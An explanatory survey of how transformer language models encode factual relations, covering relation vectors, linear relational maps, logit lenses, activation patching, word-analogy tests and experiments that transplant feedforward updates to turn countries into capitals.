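# Relation vectors and linear relational maps inside transformer language models

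## Relations, hidden states and the meaning of "linear"

Relation vectors and linear relational maps are simple mathematical descriptions of the step a language model takes from a thing to a fact about it, such as from France to Paris, when it completes a factual sentence. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all large ones are transformers, which turn each word of the input into a long list of numbers (a vector) and revise that vector through a stack of layers until it encodes a prediction. The relation vector for "capital of" is a fixed vector that, when added to the model's vector for any country, should give roughly the vector for its capital. A linear relational map multiplies the country's vector by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector, so it can stretch, rotate or discard parts of the country's vector as well as shift it.

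Both descriptions are far simpler than the network, and it is not obvious that either should work. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that a linear map reproduces the model's answers well for some relations but fails for others, even though the model gets the facts right. Where a map works, researchers can use it to read a fact from the model's internal state, or to change that state so that the model gives a different answer.

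### From a prompt to a prediction

Given the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", a competent model continues with "trumpet". A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here we treat each word as one token. The largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, for example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. An embedding matrix supplies the starting vector for each token. At this point, the vector for "Davis" encodes little more than which token it is.

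Each layer then does two things. Its attention heads copy information from one token position to another, and in models of this kind only from earlier positions to later ones. Its feedforward layer (many papers write MLP, for multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Both add their output to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream:

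new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feedforward output

A hidden state is the value of the sum at one position after a given layer. Since every layer contributes by addition, researchers can add a vector of their own and observe the effect. Elhage and colleagues also note that rotating the whole vector space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The 500th number in a hidden state therefore need not mean anything by itself, so researchers look for meaning in directions instead. Layer normalization, a rescaling step before each layer, keeps this additive picture from being strictly linear.

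The early layers add facts to the vector at the position of "Davis": that this is the musician, that he plays the trumpet, and that he was born in Alton, Illinois. According to Hernandez and colleagues, by about halfway through the network the hidden state there contains everything the model needs to predict a fact about him. A position can't attend to later positions, so this state is the same whether the prompt continues with "plays the" or "was born in". The later words determine which fact the model predicts. When the prompt ends in "plays the", attention heads in the later layers carry the relevant information to the last position, "the". The unembedding matrix turns the final hidden state at that position into a score for each of the 50,257 tokens, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities, with "trumpet" getting the highest.

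A fact of this form is a relation triple of subject, relation and object. (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet) and (Carol Jantsch, plays the instrument, tuba) share a relation, and (Rome, is-capital-of, Italy) has a different one. Here s is the hidden state at the last token of the subject after some middle layer, and o is the final-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the object, not a stored vector for the object's word. The network computes o from s and the rest of the prompt through a function F, which is nonlinear and spread over many layers. The hope is that F behaves like a much simpler function once the relation is fixed.

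### Looking inside: the logit lens and activation patching

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in *interpreting GPT*, applies the unembedding to earlier hidden states, although it is meant for the final one. Given a text that begins "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens predicts "oreceptor" as the next token at GPT-2's intermediate layers and "oregressive", which is correct, at later layers. According to nostalgebraist, the lens works partly because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer. Where their meaning changes, the lens returns nonsense, as it often does in early layers. It also misses any information that does not take the form of a next-token prediction.

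*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that does not assume fixed coordinates across layers. It multiplies the intermediate state by a matrix before applying the unembedding. This matrix is the Jacobian, or matrix of derivatives, of the final-layer state with respect to the intermediate state, averaged over a thousand prompts. The Jacobian lens gives readable output in layers where the logit lens does not, although roughly the first third of the network stays noisy. An outside group replicated the paper's core claims on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, for *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*.

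Both lenses show what a state resembles, but not whether the model relies on it. The usual causal test for that is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation in one run with the activation from another run. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting the output of one feedforward layer with the saved version. The experimenter measures how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats this for every layer. A large shift marks a layer where the network handles the landmark or looks up its location.

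The result covers only what differs between the two prompts. Both are English sentences about the location of a building, so the comparison does not reveal machinery that depends on those shared properties. Patching from a clean run into a corrupted one shows which activations are enough to restore the behaviour, while patching the other way shows which ones the behaviour needs. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results. For example, if a component works only when two inputs are both intact, restoring either input alone does nothing, but corrupting either one breaks it.

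### Two older ideas

The best-known precedent for the added vector is word2vec, a method that learns one vector per word by predicting the words nearby. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, reported that Madrid minus Spain plus France lands closer to Paris than to any other word. The subtraction isolates a "capital of" offset, and the addition applies it to a new country. Their best 300-dimensional model answered 61% of the questions on their analogy test correctly, but the test excluded the three input words as possible answers, which makes it easier than the arithmetic suggests. Accuracy also depends heavily on the questions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a similar set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and under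 30% on a larger and more varied one.

The idea of a matrix per relation is older still. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000; journal version 2001) represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix, so that multiplying the subject's vector by the matrix gives a vector close to the object's. Their toy example is arithmetic modulo 10. The digits 0 to 9 are spaced evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart, and "+3" is the matrix that rotates by 108 degrees. The digit 4 is at 144 degrees, so "+3" takes it to 252 degrees, the position of 7. They worked out this solution by hand, and their learning procedure then found an equivalent one from 70 of the 90 possible triples and completed all 90 correctly.

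A harder test used two family trees with 112 triples such as (Colin, aunt, Jennifer). With 12 triples held out of training, the system still completed every one, including cases where no training triple named either of Colin's aunts as his aunt. This required learning what "aunt" means from the other triples.

Paccanaro and Hinton trained their vectors and matrices for this purpose. Nobody trains a transformer to have a matrix for "plays the instrument", but researchers have recently studied whether ordinary next-word training produces a model that behaves as if it had one.

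### Three claims that share a word

Researchers call all of the following "linear", and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for another.

The direction claim is that a hidden state is a weighted sum, h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …, in which each d is a fixed vector for one concept and each x measures how strongly that concept is present. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) make this precise for pairs of words in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" equals αd, where d is the same for all male–female pairs and α is a positive number that may vary from pair to pair, so the differences point the same way but may have different lengths.

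The translation claim is about a relation, and it fixes the length as well:

o ≈ s + b, with the same b for every subject.

The affine claim allows a matrix:

o ≈ Ws + b, with the same W and b for every subject.

A translation is an affine map whose W is the identity matrix, so the translation claim implies the affine one. It also implies that the differences o − s share a direction, since they are all equal to b. (The logit lens, applied to s, is the extreme case in which W is the identity and b is zero.)

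The reverse implications do not hold. If the differences are parallel but unequal, o − s = αd, one average vector will overshoot for some subjects and undershoot for others. An affine map can correct this only if α is a linear function of s plus a constant, say α = w·s + c, in which case W is the identity plus the matrix dwᵀ, and b is cd. On Paccanaro and Hinton's circle, the affine claim holds exactly, but the step from 0 to 3 and the step from 1 to 4 point in directions 36 degrees apart. No single added vector can represent adding 3 modulo 10, because adding 3 ten times returns to the starting digit, whereas adding b ten times returns to the start only if b is zero.

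If we ignore layer normalization, the affine claim implies that every possible object has its own direction in the space of subject states. The unembedding scores the word "trumpet" by taking the dot product of o with a vector u. If o = Ws + b, that score is u·(Ws + b), which equals (Wᵀu)·s plus a constant. The direction for "trumpet" is therefore Wᵀu, and the larger the component of s along it, the higher the word's score.

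An affine map is also very flexible. With vectors of 1,600 numbers, W has 2.56 million entries, so some W and b will almost always fit a few dozen musicians perfectly. The claim that a relation is linear therefore has to be tested on subjects that weren't used to fit the map.

### The linear representation hypothesis

This work builds on the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of their hidden states. Reading a direction means taking the dot product of a hidden state and a vector w and treating the result as a measure of the feature. Steering along a direction means adding a multiple of a vector v to the hidden state while the model runs, to change that feature in the output.

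Using the same vector to steer and to read hidden states needs an argument, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Suppose someone re-describes the hidden states by doubling the first coordinate. A steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), because it is a displacement and stretches with the space. A reading vector (1, 1) must become (½, 1) to give the same readings. The two vectors were equal and now differ, although the model has not changed. Park and colleagues prove that the two kinds of vector correspond under a suitable inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. But as Lee and colleagues point out, the proof covers only the final layer, and relation maps usually start from the middle of the network.

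The linear representation hypothesis has also become hard to define precisely. Lee and colleagues count 447 papers that used the phrase in 2025, up from 2 in 2022. The strong form, that all features are directions, already has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), replies that the part worth defending is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, which a circular feature can still do. The weak form, that some features are directions, can hardly be refuted, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it.

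Whether a linear readout succeeds can depend on how the feature is defined. In a model that had learned the board game Othello, linear readouts trained to identify whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. Readouts of the same kind reached 99% when trained to identify whether the piece was "mine" or "yours".

Lee and colleagues therefore propose that anyone making such a claim should name the model, layer, feature and data, and say whether the claim concerns how a representation is formed or how it is used. For the trumpet example, these could be GPT-J, the hidden state at the last token of a musician's name after a chosen layer, the relation "plays the instrument", and a list of musicians. The formation claim holds if some W and b turn those states into the right instruments within a stated error. Testing the use claim requires changing the state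 for Miles Davis so that the map's output moves from "trumpet" to "guitar", running the rest of the network, and checking whether the model now outputs "guitar". A map can pass the first test and fail the second, because a hidden state may contain readable information that later layers don't use.

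## Testing word analogies on a language model's hidden states

The simplest test of the translation claim needs no training. Researchers run the model on four words, such as Athens, Greece, Beijing and China, and call their hidden states a, b, a′ and b′. (Here b is a word's state, not the fixed vector from the last section.) They then check whether a − b + b′ is closer to a′ than to the state of any other word. If adding the same vector v to any country's state gives its capital's state, then a − b = v and b′ + v = a′. The four states then form a parallelogram, so researchers call this parallelogram arithmetic.

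The test differs slightly from checking o ≈ s + b, because the state for Beijing comes from a text that contains the word "Beijing", whereas o comes from a text that stops just before it. A pass means that the model's states for countries and capitals line up in parallel. It does not establish whether the model recalls a capital by adding v.

### Choices that move the score

The arithmetic never gives exactly a′. The result is sure to be counted as correct if its distance from a′ is less than half the distance from a′ to the nearest other candidate. Accuracy therefore depends on how close together the candidates are, and an accuracy figure means little without the number of candidates. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, compare each result only with the words in the same task. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models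 provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, used GloVe vectors and ranked all 2.2 million words in the vocabulary. The top-ranked word matched a person's answer only 4.8% of the time. Vocabulary size isn't the only difference between the two tests, because Liu, Marjieh and colleagues also used looser analogies with several good answers each.

The result also depends on whether the three input words count as candidates. If a − b is short compared with the gaps between words, then b′ + (a − b) is still closest to b′, and the test returns "China" as the capital of China. Excluding the input words, as the word2vec test did, hides this failure. Feucht and colleagues include them, and the wrong answers in their tests are often input words. A useful control is to ignore a and b and rank the candidates by their similarity to b′. In GloVe space, Liu and colleagues found that this control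 put 89% of language models' answers in the top 0.1% of the vocabulary, compared with 86% for the parallelogram method.

The experimenter also has to pick a layer, a token and a prefix. When a word splits into several tokens, Feucht and colleagues take the state at the last one, since only that position can draw on the whole word. They put the same prefix before every word in a task, such as "She travelled to" for capitals. The prefix adds little bias, because whatever it contributes equally to every state cancels in a − b and is added back once with b′. It helps with ambiguous words. Without "You will have to pay in", accuracy on currencies was much lower, probably because a word like "real" doesn't look like a currency on its own. For common capitals, though, accuracy was slightly higher without a prefix.

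The best layer differs from task to task. The highest score across all layers is partly due to luck, so it is safer to choose the layer on some word pairs and measure accuracy on others.

### Concept and token subspaces

On the raw hidden states of Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model from Meta, the capital-city arithmetic works 47% of the time. Feucht and colleagues suspected that the states encoded the relation but that unrelated information obscured it. A state for "boat", for example, has to encode the word's meaning, but also that it is lowercase, starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat".

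They filtered the states with weights that the model already has. An attention head reads a hidden state through one matrix, V, and writes to the residual stream through another, O. The product OV therefore gives what the head would copy from a state if it attended to it. Earlier work by Feucht and others had identified "concept induction heads", which copy the meaning of an earlier word, and "token induction heads", which copy its literal spelling. The new method adds up the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads, out of 1,024 heads in the model:

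L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

It then multiplies every state by L and repeats the test, checking whether La − Lb + Lb′ is nearest to La′. Capital-city accuracy rises to 80%, about how often the model gets capitals right when the prompt contains five worked examples.

The same sum over the top 80 token heads works better for spelling relations, such as "code" to "coding". Plural nouns work with either matrix, but plural verbs ("search" to "searches") work only with the token matrix, possibly because verb agreement has little to do with meaning. As a control, Feucht and colleagues summed the OV matrices of all the heads. The selected heads beat this control on all 14 tasks except adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. Results were worse for present participles than for capitals, although participles look easier.

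L is the sum of 80 heads and has full rank, 4,096, so it does not strictly project onto a subspace. But when Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 largest singular values, which correspond to the directions L stretches most, and set the rest to zero, accuracy did not drop. The part of the state that carries these relations therefore fits in about a sixteenth of the dimensions.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, found the same interference in another model, Gemma-2-2b. They looked for parallelograms and for trapezoids, in which the two offsets point the same way but differ in length, and found that most candidates in the raw states were neither. The direction of greatest variation in the earliest layer tracked word length, which shifts "Switzerland" out of position relative to Austria, Vienna and Bern. The shapes became much cleaner after linear discriminant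 analysis, which keeps the directions in which groups differ most relative to the spread inside each group. That method requires labels for which pairs share a relation, so some of the improvement is built in unless one tests it on pairs left out of the fitting. The concept matrix is stronger evidence in this respect, because it comes from the model's own weights and from heads that researchers had chosen for another reason.

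Word analogies don't appear more clearly in the raw hidden states of newer and larger models. Liu and colleagues had people rate 4,048 analogies and tested how well the parallelism of the two word pairs' offsets predicted the ratings. The regression coefficient was 0.193 for GloVe vectors, 0.094 for the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B, and between 0.03 and 0.05 for those of DeepSeek-V3.1 and two Qwen3 models. These figures pool many layers and use unfiltered states, so each model could still contain a subspace where the analogies hold more cleanly. Because the coefficients are so low, a failed test on raw states is only weak evidence that a relation isn't linear.

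### Why no vector can mean "opposite"

Some relations would fail the test even in a perfectly clean subspace, for the same reason that no added vector can represent adding 3 modulo 10. If adding a vector v turned every word into its opposite, adding it to "possible" would give "impossible", and adding it again would give "possible" back. Then 2v = 0, so v would be zero and could not change any word. The same holds for any symmetric relation, such as "is married to" or "is a synonym of".

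A single vector v fits a symmetric relation poorly even when errors are allowed. If b = a + v + e₁ and a = b + v + e₂, then 2v = −(e₁ + e₂), so the errors are on average at least as long as v. Estimating v by averaging the differences over a list that contains each pair in both directions gives exactly zero. An affine map can represent a symmetric relation, because a matrix that flips the sign of one coordinate, for example, gives back the original vector when applied twice.

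Feucht and colleagues give this argument for expecting low accuracy on the "opposite" task, but it doesn't quite cover that task. It rules out a single vector that maps each word in a pair to the other. The task's pairs all go from the plain word to the negated one, as in (likely, unlikely), and the argument allows a vector for "add a negating prefix", since nobody adds the prefix twice.

### Vectors for a pair of words

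Parallelogram arithmetic computes the relation between two words from their separate vectors. A model can instead read both words together and produce one vector for the pair, called a relation embedding. Two pairs are then analogous if their embeddings have a high cosine similarity, meaning they point in nearly the same direction. The difference a − b is the simplest relation embedding, but it handles symmetric relations badly. The vector for (hot, cold) is exactly the reverse of the vector for (cold, hot), although both are pairs of opposites. A network that reads both words together can give both pairs the same vector.

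Bouraoui, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2020) took an early step in this direction in *Inducing Relational Knowledge from BERT*, with BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks in sentences. For each relation, they searched a collection of texts for sentences that express it, put new word pairs into those sentences, and used BERT to test whether the results read naturally. How well this worked depended a good deal on the choice of sentence.

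In 2021, Ushio and colleagues tested whether pretrained models recognize analogies without further training. They had models score statements of the form "A is to B what C is to D" and picked the most probable one. The models did poorly unless the researchers carefully tuned the scoring formula. The group then trained a model for this task, RelBERT. They introduced it in *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) and extended it in a longer paper, *RelBERT* (Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert, 2023).

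RelBERT starts from RoBERTa, a successor of BERT. It reads a template such as "Today, I finally discovered the relation between Paris and France", followed by a clause with a blank in it, and averages the output vectors of all tokens except the blank. Training pulls pairs with the same relation together and pushes other pairs apart. For a pair with embedding x, another pair p with the same relation, and pairs n with different relations, the loss is

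−log [ exp(cos(x, p)/τ) / (exp(cos(x, p)/τ) + Σₙ exp(cos(x, n)/τ)) ]

with τ = 0.5. The loss is small when x is much closer to p than to any n. The training set, RelSim, is tiny. It has 79 fine-grained relations, such as "object and component", grouped into ten broader ones, and Ushio and colleagues trained on about 15 pairs per relation.

They tested it on nine sets of multiple-choice analogy questions, four of which appear below. SAT comes from US college admission tests. Google covers capitals, currencies and grammar. SCAN covers scientific and metaphorical comparisons, with about 74 options per question. T-REX covers facts about named people, places and organizations. The fastText row uses differences between word vectors, and the two rows below it use scores for whole statements.

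| Accuracy (%) | SAT | Google | SCAN | T-REX | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.0 | 25.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 15.8 |
| fastText differences | 47.1 | 94.6 | 21.7 | 23.0 | 45.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, not fine-tuned | 40.6 | 88.8 | 12.1 | 36.1 | 44.7 |
| Flan-UL2 | 50.0 | 91.8 | 13.4 | 36.1 | 49.7 |
| RelBERT-large | 73.3 | 95.2 | 27.2 | 64.5 | 65.0 |

Plain vector differences do well on the Google analogy benchmark, which contains the kind of question that made word2vec famous. Their results on another benchmark, BATS, depend on the type of relation. fastText scores 88.5% on grammatical relations, close to RelBERT-large's 90.0%, and both score about 71% on encyclopedic relations. On relations of word meaning, such as synonyms and antonyms, fastText scores 34.0%, not far above the 25% expected by chance, while RelBERT-large scores 72.4%.

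RelBERT does well on T-REX even though its training data contained no named entities. Removing a whole relation from the training data, such as part–whole, lowers the score on that relation by a few points at most and sometimes raises it. Ushio and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model already represents common relations explicitly in some form. That is plausible, but RelBERT gets these results after a little fine-tuning, which changes RoBERTa's weights, so they don't show that the original hidden states already contain relation vectors.

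Es-sebbani, Marquer and Bouraoui (2025), in *Modeling Complex Semantics Relations with Contrastively Fine-Tuned Relational Encoders*, trained successors to RelBERT with the same kind of loss on more varied data. They used Llama-3.1-8B to generate 80,239 triples in 16 categories. People checked a sample and found about 3% malformed and about 4% false. Trained on these triples and the older training sets, their best single-template model averaged 66.2% on eight of the nine analogy benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for RelBERT. A variant that encodes the two words separately and multiplies their vectors element by element reached only 43.5%, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from encoding the words together.

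They also report that their method beats RelBERT at sorting word pairs into relation types, 87.2 to 74.2 on an accuracy-like score averaged over five datasets. But Ushio and colleagues reported RelBERT scores that average 86.3 on the same datasets, so the real lead may be about one point.

Large general models have since caught up with these specialized ones. GPT-4 answered 79.6% of the SAT questions correctly with one prompt, ahead of RelBERT, but only 62.5% with another. In the comparison by Es-sebbani and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 74.8% with five examples in the prompt, but it was tested on only the first 100 questions of each benchmark. It did worse than the small encoders on ConceptNet, a set of common-sense relations with about 17 options per question (26%, against 47% for RelBERT). Liu and colleagues found that by 2026 people rated GPT-5-mini's analogies 0.18 points higher than other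 people's on a seven-point scale. The gap closed when the researchers compared only the most common answers, because people had produced more weak analogies.

### A small transformer that learns to add

Good answers and weak parallelograms in raw states don't settle whether transformers ever solve analogies by vector addition. To test this, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*. They invented two groups of entities and gave every ordered pair in the first group a random relation label. The second group has the same pattern: if relation 12 leads from entity A to entity B, it also leads from A's counterpart to B's counterpart. A special token f means "the counterpart of". The model trains on most of the counterpart facts and must infer the rest from each entity's relations to the others.

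The default model has one layer, one attention head and vectors of 128 numbers. It first memorizes the training facts, then learns to chain two relations, and only later gets unseen counterparts right. By that point it has arranged its embeddings so that the two groups match. To answer "A, f", the attention head copies the vector for A to the position of f, and the residual stream adds it to the vector for f:

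target ≈ source + f

This is a translation that the model learned without having it built in. As evidence, Minegishi and colleagues track the cosine similarity between f and the difference (target − source), taking the target's vector from the unembedding, and find that it rises together with accuracy on the unseen facts. Attention from f to the source tends to grow before accuracy does.

The ability doesn't appear with only 100 relation labels or when the researchers withhold 90% of the counterpart facts, and in some runs it appears and then vanishes. Mild weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) makes it appear sooner, but strong weight decay prevents it. It almost never appears with vectors of 64 numbers, and it is harder to get with 512 than with 128 or 256. By default, each run tests only one counterpart fact, because twenty entities yield ten such facts and the researchers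 withhold a tenth of them.

To test whether real language models do something similar, Minegishi and colleagues gave Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) a prompt that poses the same kind of puzzle with arbitrary symbols. In the later layers, the states of counterparts move closer together, and the probability that the logit lens assigns to the right answer rises at about the same depth. This is weaker evidence than in the small model, because counterparts can move closer together without the same vector separating every pair. Most of the evidence for both the small model and Gemma 2 is correlational, and Minegishi and colleagues list targeted activation patching as future work.

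## Finding the additive update that turns a subject into its attribute

To test whether a model adds a vector when it recalls a fact, researchers have to look at the last token of a prompt that stops just before the answer, such as "What is the capital of Poland? A:". In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) did this with the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium and found a layer whose feedforward output turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". Inserting the same output into a meaningless prompt that stopped just before "China" often pushed "Beijing" up the list of predictions.

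### What a feedforward layer adds

A feedforward layer compares the hidden state x with a set of key vectors k, passes each result through a nonlinear function f, and uses the resulting numbers as weights in a sum:

feedforward output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = f(x·kᵢ)

The keys and the value vectors v are fixed after training, and only the coefficients m depend on the input. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 value vectors in each of its 12 layers.

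Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, interpreted each value vector by applying the unembedding to it, as the logit lens does with a hidden state. If e is the unembedding vector for a word, adding mᵢvᵢ to the hidden state multiplies that word's probability by exp(mᵢ e·vᵢ), before the softmax rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. Since e·vᵢ is the same for every input, each value vector always promotes the same words, and mᵢ sets how strongly. One value vector in GPT-2 promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another promotes "which", "whose" and "whom".

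Graduate students looked for shared concepts among the 30 top-scoring tokens of sampled value vectors. In GPT-2 they could assign 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. For the output of a whole layer, the figure was 12% once they left out function words and punctuation. A layer's output is therefore harder to interpret than the individual value vectors it sums, which matters here because Merullo and colleagues moved a whole layer's output.

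Geva's group also found that feedforward layers work mainly by promoting words. A few value vectors strongly raise the scores of words that reach first place and stay there. Words that lose first place get a mean score near zero from the layer's ten largest contributions, so they drop because other words overtake them.

### Three stages of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how facts reach the last token in the 48-layer GPT-2 and in GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They mainly used attention knockout, which meant stopping the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions over several neighbouring layers and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. They describe three stages, using the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" and the answer "Apple"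 as an example.

1. **Subject enrichment.** Early layers add facts to the state at the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", the unembedding turns that state into words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Setting ten early feedforward layers to zero at that position lowers this share by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention layers lowers it by less than 30%.
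2. **The relation reaches the last token.** Blocking attention to the words outside the subject, such as "is owned by", cuts the probability of the right answer by 35–45%.
3. **Attribute extraction.** Blocking attention to the subject cuts it by up to 60%, and the damage peaks in later layers than it does for the relation words.

Attention heads do most of the extraction. In 68.2% of queries to GPT-2, the model's answer is the top word in the output of at least one attention layer at the last position, compared with 31.3% for feedforward layers. The answer ranks only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so the heads don't simply copy the top word from there.

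Knockout in one set of layers doesn't remove information that moved earlier, so it is a rough test of timing. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) checked the order another way in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The experiment took the last-token state from a prompt asking for Japan's language and put it into a prompt asking for France's capital. At the best middle layer of each model, 79–86% of these transplants produced the new relation applied to the old subject ("French"), and at most 11% produced the copied answer ("Japanese"). In late layers, the copied answer was more common. The relation began to control the prediction at the last token 10 to 16 layers before the subject did.

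The relative importance of attention and feedforward layers varies across models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feedforward layers are important in GPT-type models, but finds that attention matters more in models built on Qwen.

### From "Poland" to "Warsaw", layer by layer

Merullo and colleagues found cases where the last token first receives the subject and a feedforward layer then converts it into the answer, unlike the account above, in which attention heads deliver the finished answer. They gave GPT-2 Medium one worked example (the capital of Somalia), asked for the capital of Poland, and applied the logit lens at the last token after every layer (numbered 0 to 23). The early layers gave nonsense. The top word was "St" at layer 14, "Poland" from layer 15 to 18, and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onward.

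They call the "Poland" stage argument formation, the switch to "Warsaw" function application, and the stable stretch afterwards saturation. On a plot of the two words' ranks by layer, the lines cross in an X. The X appears at a similar relative depth in models from 124 million to 176 billion parameters, and tends to be clearer in models with more layers. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that when Gemma-3-4B-it is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" appears at the last token in an earlier layer than "Austin". For cities outside the US, the pattern mostly disappears, and the capital appears at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of prompts.

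Saturation is partly an artifact of plotting ranks. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) plotted probabilities for the smallest GPT-2 and found that the capital's probability falls sharply in the last two layers.

The switch at layer 19 happens inside the layer. After the attention step the state still decodes to "Poland", and after the feedforward step it decodes to "Warsaw":

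state after layer 19 = state after attention + Δ

Here Δ is the output of the layer 19 feedforward network. If the model finds capitals by translation, the same Δ should turn "China" into "Beijing". This translation starts from the copy of the subject at the last token, whereas the translation o ≈ s + b starts from the state at the subject's position.

### Moving the update into a nonsense prompt

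Merullo and colleagues tested this in four steps.

1. Run the question about Poland and save Δ.
2. Write a prompt that has nothing to do with capitals: "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model expects the pattern to continue, so "China" rises to the top at the last token.
3. Run this prompt, but replace the feedforward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with Δ.
4. Check where "Beijing" ranks among the predictions.

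They did the same for two other tasks, each with a Δ from a single prompt.

| Task | Example | Correct word ranked first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | China → Beijing | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Uppercasing | silver → Silver | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Past tense | abolish → abolished | 7.8% | about 19% |

In many of the remaining cases, the correct word rose in rank without reaching first place. For world capitals, the average rank improved from about 10th to 3rd, and for US state capitals, which the original task did not include, from 17th to 4th. Sometimes the model gave the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that many failures involve countries whose capitals the model has barely learned. Tokenization also makes the task harder. The tokenizer splits "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple", so the uppercasing vector has to lead from "purple" to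 the fragment "Pur", which begins many other words.

Replacing a single layer's output raises the correct word's rank, but not to first place, and the gain is about the same for any layer from 18 onward. They take this as a sign that the model moves towards the answer in several similar steps.

The vector Δ also helps GPT-2 Medium answer real questions. Without a worked example, the model tends to begin its answer to the Poland question with "The", although "Poland" is the top word at layers 18 to 22. Replacing the last five feedforward outputs with Δ raised the share of questions the model answered correctly right away from 5.6% to 33.0%.

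### What the transplant proves

Δ comes from a prompt about Poland, so if it merely carried the answer, the model would output "Warsaw" after the transplant, which it doesn't. The nonsense prompt contains no request for a capital, so the request must come from Δ.

The result does not mean that Δ contains the fact that Beijing is the capital of China. If we ignore layer normalization, adding Δ to a state x n times changes the score of a word with unembedding vector e to

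e·x + n(e·Δ)

The second term is the same for every country. Δ can therefore raise capitals above countries, but it can't determine that China's capital is Beijing and Poland's is Warsaw. That information must come from x or from the attention heads in layers 18 to 23, because the experiment fixes every feedforward output in those layers. The heads can still read the two earlier occurrences of "China", where the model may already have stored "Beijing", so the test doesn't show which of the two sources supplies the answer.

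It also doesn't show that the model normally works this way. The model computed Δ once, at layer 19, but the experiment inserts it at six layers in place of whatever those layers would have added. A success means that a fixed vector is enough to produce the answer in this altered network. An uppercasing test helps separate the vector's effect from that of the deletion. GPT-2 Medium answered 4.5% of the questions correctly with the top third of its feedforward layers removed, 29.5% with the uppercasing vector in their place, and 41% when intact. Subtracting the vector instead brought accuracy to zero, because the model then tended to write the word in lowercase.

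### Which models and relations it works for

In GPT-J the same procedure works well for uppercasing but only weakly for capital cities and past tenses. The best layers to replace differ between models, so the weak results could come from a poor choice of layers or from a real difference in how GPT-J finds capital cities.

The X pattern also depends on the relation. Merullo and colleagues tried three relations that are not one-to-one: animals to their categories, people to nationalities, and countries to official languages. GPT-2 Medium got 73% of nationalities and 71% of languages right, but the subject did not surface before the answer. The kind of subject can't explain the difference, because countries are also the subjects in the capitals task. Adding the same vector to every state preserves the distances between them, so it can't bring the states for two French writers closer together,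 though both could still decode to "French". Two new one-to-one relations showed the X on average, and noun plurals showed it only some of the time. This evidence comes from decoding alone, on a handful of relations.

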